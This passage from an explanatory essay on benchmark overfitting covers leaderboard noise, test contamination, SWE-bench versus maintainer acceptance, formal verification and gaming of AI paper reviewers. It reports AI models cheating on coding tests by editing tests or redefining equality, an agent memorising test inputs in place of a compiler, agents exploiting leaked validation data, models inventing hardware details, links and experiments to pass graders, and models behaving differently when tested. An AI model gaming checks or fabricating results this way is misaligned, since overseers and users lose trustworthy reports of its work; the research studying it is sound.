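Each of those sheets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On the 1,000 yes/no questions, 100 random sheets give a final score of about 57%, and 1,000 sheets give about 71%, compared with 55% from picking the best single sheet out of 1,000. The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on fresh questions. For modest numbers of attempts, the false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*), much faster than the √(log *k*/*n*) from picking the best single sheet.

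An honest analyst can make a test less informative by reusing it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the data were random, no classifier could really beat 50% accuracy. The analyst trained on half the examples and kept the other half as a holdout set. She picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then let them vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. She had checked each attribute against that set as a precaution, so the classifier was tested on data that had helped to build it.

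### Leaderboards that reveal less

Both failures depend on how much each score reveals. Dwork and colleagues therefore put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks about a classifier, the program compares its accuracy on the training and holdout halves of the data. If the difference is less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

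The size of the holdout set Thresholdout requires grows with the logarithm of the number of questions asked, as it would if the analyst had fixed them all beforehand. It also grows with the budget, which is the number of questions allowed to expose overfitting, roughly as its square root when the budget is large. An analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants in the proof are large. To guarantee errors below 5 points with 95% confidence over 1,000 questions, the theorem requires about 7 million examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% result. When they made 20 of the attributes mildly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

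Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler and suits a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's best score is 80%. If the team's next submission scores 81.3%, the leaderboard shows 81%. If it scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%, and the team can't tell whether the submission narrowly missed the margin or scored far lower.

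The error here is the largest gap, at any stage, between the published best score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Ignoring constants, the results compare as follows:

| Leaderboard | Worst-case error | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with precise scores | at least √(*k*/*n*) | 100 times as many submissions can make the error 10 times larger |
| Ladder | at most (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) | More submissions hardly matter, but halving the error takes about 8 times as many items |
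| Any possible method | at least √(log *k*/*n*) | Halving the error takes at least 4 times as many items |

The Ladder works because it limits how many different histories a participant can see. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". If it allows 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh. Each history leads to one final model, so the effect is the same as choosing from 14 million models listed in advance. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 16. With 5,000 test items, the seventh score is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence.

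Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the rankings changed very little. That competition had shown little overfitting anyway, so the result mainly suggests that the Ladder does no harm. The Ladder can fail if one person opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

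### ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, thousands of researchers had tuned their models on the same few image benchmarks, which in theory could have caused serious overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for two of the benchmarks: ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the labelling procedures as closely as they could.

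Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. At first sight this looks like adaptive overfitting. But later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so their scores should have fallen furthest, and they fell least. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped 12.5 points on ImageNet, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model tested dropped 10.7, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, the scores followed a straight line:

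new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, meaning that each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.69 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to slightly harder images, since they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by keeping only the easiest of their new candidates. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the old scores were still good for comparing models, but they overstated how well any of the models would do on new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure.

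Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison because it randomly splits each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. The largest competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, the voting attack could have raised the accuracy of pure guessing to about 58%, but the public and private scores were nearly the same.

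Among 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only one showed a large discrepancy across all submissions, and its organisers confirmed problems with the data split. Two more stood out when only the top tenth of submissions were considered. One had a public test set of just 90 items, and the other had taken all its recordings from seven people. Elsewhere the effect was typically under 1 point, though not always zero, since gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common among top submissions than among teams' first attempts.

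Results for automated tuning are similar but slightly less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed searches in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the best. About 60% of the searches showed no overfitting of this kind. In the rest it was usually mild, but in some cases the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

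### Why the damage was small

Part of the explanation is that Kaggle participants weren't trying to exploit the public leaderboard. Scores on the private items determine the winner, so a team gains nothing from a public score that doesn't carry over to those items. Developers also tend to ignore tiny differences in score. Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who checks only whether a new model is clearly better than the last is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

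Another explanation is that competing models often give the same answers to nearly every item, so testing one more adds few new chances of a lucky score. Having many classes also makes the voting attack less effective, because a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are short. A machine-learning researcher may run hundreds of experiments but often ends up with a brief recipe, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. A recipe that fits in a few words can't carry much information about particular test items. The researchers had AI agents run by Claude, Anthropic's language model, develop models for eight datasets while seeing only their scores on a validation set. A second agent condensed each successful strategy into 32 tokens. A third rebuilt the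 model from that summary and the training data, without seeing the validation set. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

The agents themselves showed no sign of overfitting on any of the eight datasets, in runs of up to several hundred rounds. They did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had improved. The older finding therefore seems to hold for language models that do research, at least when they see only scores.

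In reinforcement learning on a rubric, by contrast, the grader's feedback directly changes billions of parameters, and nobody condenses the result into a short recipe. New questions may not expose the habits a model learns this way, because habits that score well under one rubric also score well under similar ones, as they did for the medical model of Mahmoud and colleagues.

### Test items in the training data

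Kaggle participants had to work without the correct answers, but a language model's training data may include them. Developers train these models on huge collections of text from the web, where people publish and discuss benchmark questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test items. It will score 64%. A larger test would reduce the error due to chance, but it wouldn't reduce this error if the same share of its items had leaked.

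In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many agents then trained on those examples. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had validation results more than 10% better than their results on untouched data. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from 128-token summaries without access to the examples. By flagging each checkpoint whose rebuilt version failed to match the original's score, the researchers caught all 38 inflated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

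The 38 cases show what agents can do with leaked items when someone pushes them to exploit the leak, but not how often public benchmarks leak. For several tasks, the researchers also made cheating more rewarding by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. They acknowledge that their main experiment can't fully rule out leakage, since Claude may have seen some of the datasets during its original training. Data collected after a model's training cutoff would be a better check.

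Models can also benefit from training on material that only resembles the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of data from the site, keeping the total amount of training constant, and tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts for which a language model judges the answers. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A general improvement in the model should have raised performance on those tasks too.

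LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a result on ArenaHard is not reliable evidence about Chatbot Arena, which the company runs with human voters and new prompts. That objection is fair when applied to claims about the Arena's rankings, but the ArenaHard experiment is still valid evidence about fixed tests.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep writing new prompts, so its test set is not fixed. A developer can still benefit from luck by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

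Two identical copies of one Cohere model, entered on LMArena to test how much luck affected the scores, received 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't differ significantly. The problem remains, however, because a developer who is allowed to choose between two noisy scores will naturally publish the higher one.

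The size of the advantage is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena says the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimates a gain of only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The margins of error on the identical copies were about ±21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points from luck alone. More votes would reduce this gain, so LMArena's figure is plausible for well-tested models, while a gain of 100 points would require variants whose scores differ much more than those of identical copies.

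Fresh votes after release gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck, unless earlier votes keep dominating the average. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh, Nan and colleagues want developers to publish every score, including those of private variants, which would let readers see how many variants the winner was chosen from.

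### Right once, wrong the next time

A single run through a fixed test is also weak evidence of whether a model would get the same question right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

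Ordinary unreliability can produce a gap this large even if models have not memorised the familiar version of each question. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them, which makes memorisation less likely. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests a real weakness more than leaked questions. The gap still matters to users, because somebody who automates a task needs the model to succeed every time.

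The selection of questions also affects scores on this benchmark. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the same models should do somewhat better on a second try without having improved. The filter also favors questions that expose those five models' particular weaknesses, which puts them at a disadvantage against newer models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months, and some of that progress may come from how the developers chose the questions.

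Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so even consistent success on new variants of the test may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

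## Software tests, formal proofs and acceptance by experts

In software, researchers can compare a fixed test with the judgement it stands in for by asking *maintainers* whether they would accept code that passed the tests. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes to accept in an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes.

### How tests judge code

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is a collection of such tests and works like a rubric on which every criterion is compulsory. A computer grades the code by running it, so it doesn't give credit for a loose match as a language model might. But a suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of and rarely checks whether other programmers can read the code.

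SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard example, has 500 tasks taken from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). A model receives the original problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything they cover. In one task, a function in an algebra library crashes on the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that it returns the right expression after the change.

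OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks, and the screening removed 68% of them. The developers looked mainly for vague descriptions and tests that might reject a correct solution. They paid much less attention to tests that might pass a change a maintainer would refuse.

### What maintainers accept

In August 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked whether code that passes tests is also ready to use. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none ready to merge into the projects' code. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that these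 four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on the original tasks.

Four changes is a small sample, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of its projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed. They worked on GitHub as usual, but without the projects' automated checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

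The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of these rejections probably concerned details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore treats 68% as the most that good code can expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

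The adjusted rate is the share of a model's changes that the maintainers accept, divided by the share of human changes they accept, which is 68%. If they accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because every human change passed the tests. An AI change that failed the tests counts as rejected.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *t* is the percentage of tasks on which the models passed the tests and *m* the percentage on which the maintainers accepted the change, then

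*t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *t* ≈ 58 and *m* ≈ 23. The adjustment raises the 23% to about 33%. So even after allowing for disagreement among reviewers, over 40% of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes from their own projects and accepted them more readily, which would inflate the gap. But the adjustment assumes that reviewers never accept a bad change by mistake, and if they sometimes do, the gap is underestimated. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had a single reviewer, who may have been strict.

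The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem, which the tests are supposed to detect. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

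METR also expressed the results as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are extrapolated from a narrow range of tasks, but the difference is large.

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing, and METR calls its own evidence on this weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

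The results also don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

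Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tested more recent models against maintainers' standards. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for an acceptable change, spending about 40 hours per task. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. The October version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), scores a change zero if it fails any blocker and gives other changes a weighted rubric score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

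These scores can't be compared with METR's 33%, because the tasks are larger and a rubric score isn't an acceptance rate. They do suggest that the problem persists in newer models than those METR tested. Many of the new criteria cover things a good programmer would infer. For example, if a bug report mentions one faulty function and a neighbouring function has the same fault, a thorough change fixes both. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which skills the benchmark rewards. FrontierCode also turns the maintainers' judgement back into a fixed rubric, which developers can adapt to as they can to any other.

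The maintainers' judgement is also a proxy for quality. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found cases that the merged code had missed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. Nearly half of the 30 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Expert acceptance is therefore a useful reference score, but anyone who wants faster software still has to measure its speed.

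### Falling short and exploiting the tests

Because SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, most of the gap METR found probably comes from genuine attempts that fall short. An agent that can see the tests could instead write code that only satisfies them. For example, if the only test for a sorting function uses the input [3, 1, 2], the agent could return [1, 2, 3] whenever it gets that input and pass without sorting anything.

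*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this separately by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Models were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Honest work therefore always fails, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

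GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one test expected the wrong value, and on 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected value. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counting calls to a function so that the function could return different answers to the same input.

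Small changes to the set-up had large effects. All the rates below are for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

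The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero in all the models, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. These rates show what 2025 models did when honest work couldn't pass, which seldom happens in ordinary work, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in general.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that an agent can complete honestly. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would ask for both in one query. The description already requires such combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. The measure is

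gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and longer searches for a solution didn't reliably close the gap. In one case, an agent asked to build a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

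Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A programmer who builds each feature carefully but fails to make them work together would produce the same gap, and equally broken software, without exploiting anything. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but in SpecBench more capable models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill.

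### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

The tests still rejected correct work. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

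About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further progress would have depended increasingly on the faulty problems.

The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This adds to the problem of faulty tests, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply a name that nobody could work out from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its recorded reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the software release that had introduced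 it.

OpenAI's audit suggests that the true gap may be somewhat smaller than the one METR found. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, after finding an exception in only one of 27 issues it checked, but some of the changes it counted as rejected may have been acceptable. OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model often failed.

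### A criterion that does not wear out

A mathematical proof that a computer can check is a different kind of criterion. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a formal argument against fixed rules. If the proof assistant is sound and accepts the argument, the stated property holds.

Selecting proofs that pass the checker therefore does no harm. A developer can generate 1,000 candidate proofs, keep the only one that passes, and rely on it completely, whereas the best of 1,000 guessers on a yes/no test looks better than it is. A model can also train against the checker for years without making the next accepted proof any less trustworthy.

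In October 2026, Anthropic and the software verification company Theorem applied this method to 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the code, would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs. The work exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes. When Claude found a fault, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof.

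These guarantees cover particular properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs were single-threaded and written for one type of processor, and they were verified using a simplified model of Linux. A proof removes the grader's errors, but it doesn't fix omissions in the specification. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would be useless, but it could satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes, just as the long paracetamol answer satisfied a rubric that didn't mention sachets.

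Writing down the right rule can be the hardest part of verifying software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by constructing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the broken rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of inferring the rule, because supplying the broken rule also told the model where to look.

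A specification can also differ from the software people run. FlashProve is an Anthropic prototype for proving which language model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that it exists as a research paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and that its developers don't promise that the three agree. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code by hand.

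### Solved problems and understanding

In mathematics, the specification is usually clear because the theorem states what to prove. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had written of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that the computer is much pickier than he is, but that he didn't yet understand the proof. Alpöge said that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

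Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned about this separation. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the declaration came days after OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours.

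Their argument applies even if every proof is correct. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of new insight because people could seldom do it without developing new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas, connecting them to earlier work and teaching them to students. If AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, they can collect solutions much faster than anyone can do this work. The signatories fear that students will lose problems they would have learned from, and that new ideas will never become common knowledge.

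Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and that they could also interpret AI proofs together. This is a good answer for any single proof, since a correct proof that nobody understands today can still teach people something later. It is less convincing about the pace of AI proofs, because if solutions arrive faster than the people willing to interpret them can study them, the backlog will grow.

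## Rewriting papers to satisfy checklists and AI reviewers

In 2024, everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS had to attach a checklist of 15 questions, which the organisers had carried over from previous years. Authors had to state, for example, whether the paper discussed its limitations, reported error bars and described the computing resources used in its experiments. They answered each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and added a short justification. The answers were meant to indicate qualities such as honesty and reproducibility.

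In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It compared each checklist answer and justification with the paper, then either passed the answer or marked it as needing improvement. Authors made 234 submissions for 184 different papers. Only the authors saw the results, so the assistant did not affect which papers the conference accepted.

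Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or checklist. The assistant was strict, giving every submission at least eight "needs improvement" marks out of 15. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52 comments) and too strict (14).

Authors resubmitted 40 of the papers and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. A longer justification can help a reader find the right part of a paper, but it adds nothing to the paper itself.

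Goldberg and colleagues then tested what might happen if a conference used the assistant to verify compliance. They had another model, GPT-4o, revise the justifications over three rounds in response to the assistant's feedback, leaving the papers unchanged. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. They had the assistant grade the best justifications three more times, so the rise wasn't just luck from choosing the best of several attempts. The passing justifications included a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper or the original justification, and a placeholder link presented as a code repository.

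The assistant had the paper's text, so a better grader could have noticed that it contained no hardware description. But the assistant couldn't open links, and no reading of the text would have shown that the repository didn't exist. Some of the rise may also have been deserved, since an author whose paper met a requirement may have lost marks unfairly for too brief a justification and then corrected this with a fuller one. The researchers found the invented answers by reading through the changes, but they didn't estimate how common such answers were.

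### One automatic rewrite

Review forms require broader judgements than checklists. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and give it an overall rating from 1 to 10. Many reviewers now leave these judgements to an *AI reviewer*, a language model that reviews or scores scientific manuscripts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026. Detection software had classed 21% of them as entirely AI-generated.

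They also picked 60 papers from the conference at random and had a language model rewrite each one in a single pass to get a higher score from an AI reviewer. They tried 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Every reviewing model raised scores more often than it lowered them. The increases tended to be larger with GPT reviewers than with Claude, perhaps because GPT models had done all the rewriting and language models tend to favour text like their own.

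Most of the changes were stylistic. The rewriting model added about 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may", and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis per paper, such as "robust", and removed 23. The abstracts and introductions of different papers became more alike. Baumann and colleagues worry that if many authors rewrite papers this way, scientific writing will converge on the style that AI reviewers score highly.

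The rewriting model also changed the papers' content. When the researchers read five rewrites that had gained at least one point, they found accuracy figures from an invented experiment in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. These changes made the papers worse, so an AI reviewer that raises their scores makes a more serious mistake than one that rewards polished prose. Because the researchers chose these five for their large gains, the sample can't show how much of the average 0.45-point gain came from invented material.

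### Questions that authors can predict

Rewriting is easier if an author can guess the reviewer's objections. In the simulated reviews of the 60 papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of the papers and "how sensitive is the method to the choice of" for 13%. GPT-5.1's most common phrase, "if not, can you comment on", also appeared for 13%. In ICLR reviews written by people, with or without AI help, no phrase appeared in more than about 0.5%.

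A question about sensitivity is often useful, but if a reviewer asks it about nearly every paper, it becomes in effect a fixed, unwritten criterion. An author can anticipate the question by adding a paragraph on sensitivity before submitting, whether or not they have investigated it properly.

The real AI-generated reviews at ICLR were much less repetitive than the simulated GPT-5.1 reviews, and their most common phrase appeared in only 0.8% of them. Their average similarity to one another was 0.486, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.467 for the other ICLR reviews and 0.646 for the simulated ones. The real reviews probably varied more because people at ICLR used many models and prompts, while the simulation used one fixed prompt. Predictable questions are therefore mainly a risk for a conference that runs the same AI reviewer on every paper, which is probably the simplest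 way to automate reviewing.

AI reviewers also agree with each other about scores more than human reviewers do. In the sample of 60 papers, the correlation between the GPT-5.1 and Claude scores was 0.49, while the correlation between two human reviewers was 0.14. An AI reviewer and a human agreed about as well as two humans did (0.15), so low agreement with humans isn't in itself a reason to reject AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues are more concerned about shared errors. Human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a conference combines their views, but a rewrite that raises one language model's score may well raise the scores other models give.

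### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, made a much smaller change, replacing only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. They used 100 papers: 40 that ICLR had rejected in 2025, 40 AI-generated papers that a conference for such work had rejected, and 20 published in *Nature Communications*.

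The researchers tried three kinds of new abstract. One kept the meaning of the original, another was written from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's contribution. In each case, they generated several versions and kept the one that an AI reviewer scored highest. They then compared eight AI reviews of the paper with its old abstract to eight with the new one, and counted a success only if the increase in score was statistically significant at the 5% level.

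About 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers were successes when the best of the three kinds was used for each paper. The successful papers' scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers' scores hadn't changed, the average rise across all 80 would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, close to what Baumann and colleagues got by rewriting entire papers.

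The 38% includes some luck, because each paper had three chances to succeed. Even if the new abstracts had no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success for about 14% of papers. For the *Nature Communications* articles, the researchers used only the fresh abstracts. These succeeded for four of the 20 articles (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini, which is the number expected by chance alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because the articles are longer, and the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of the text.

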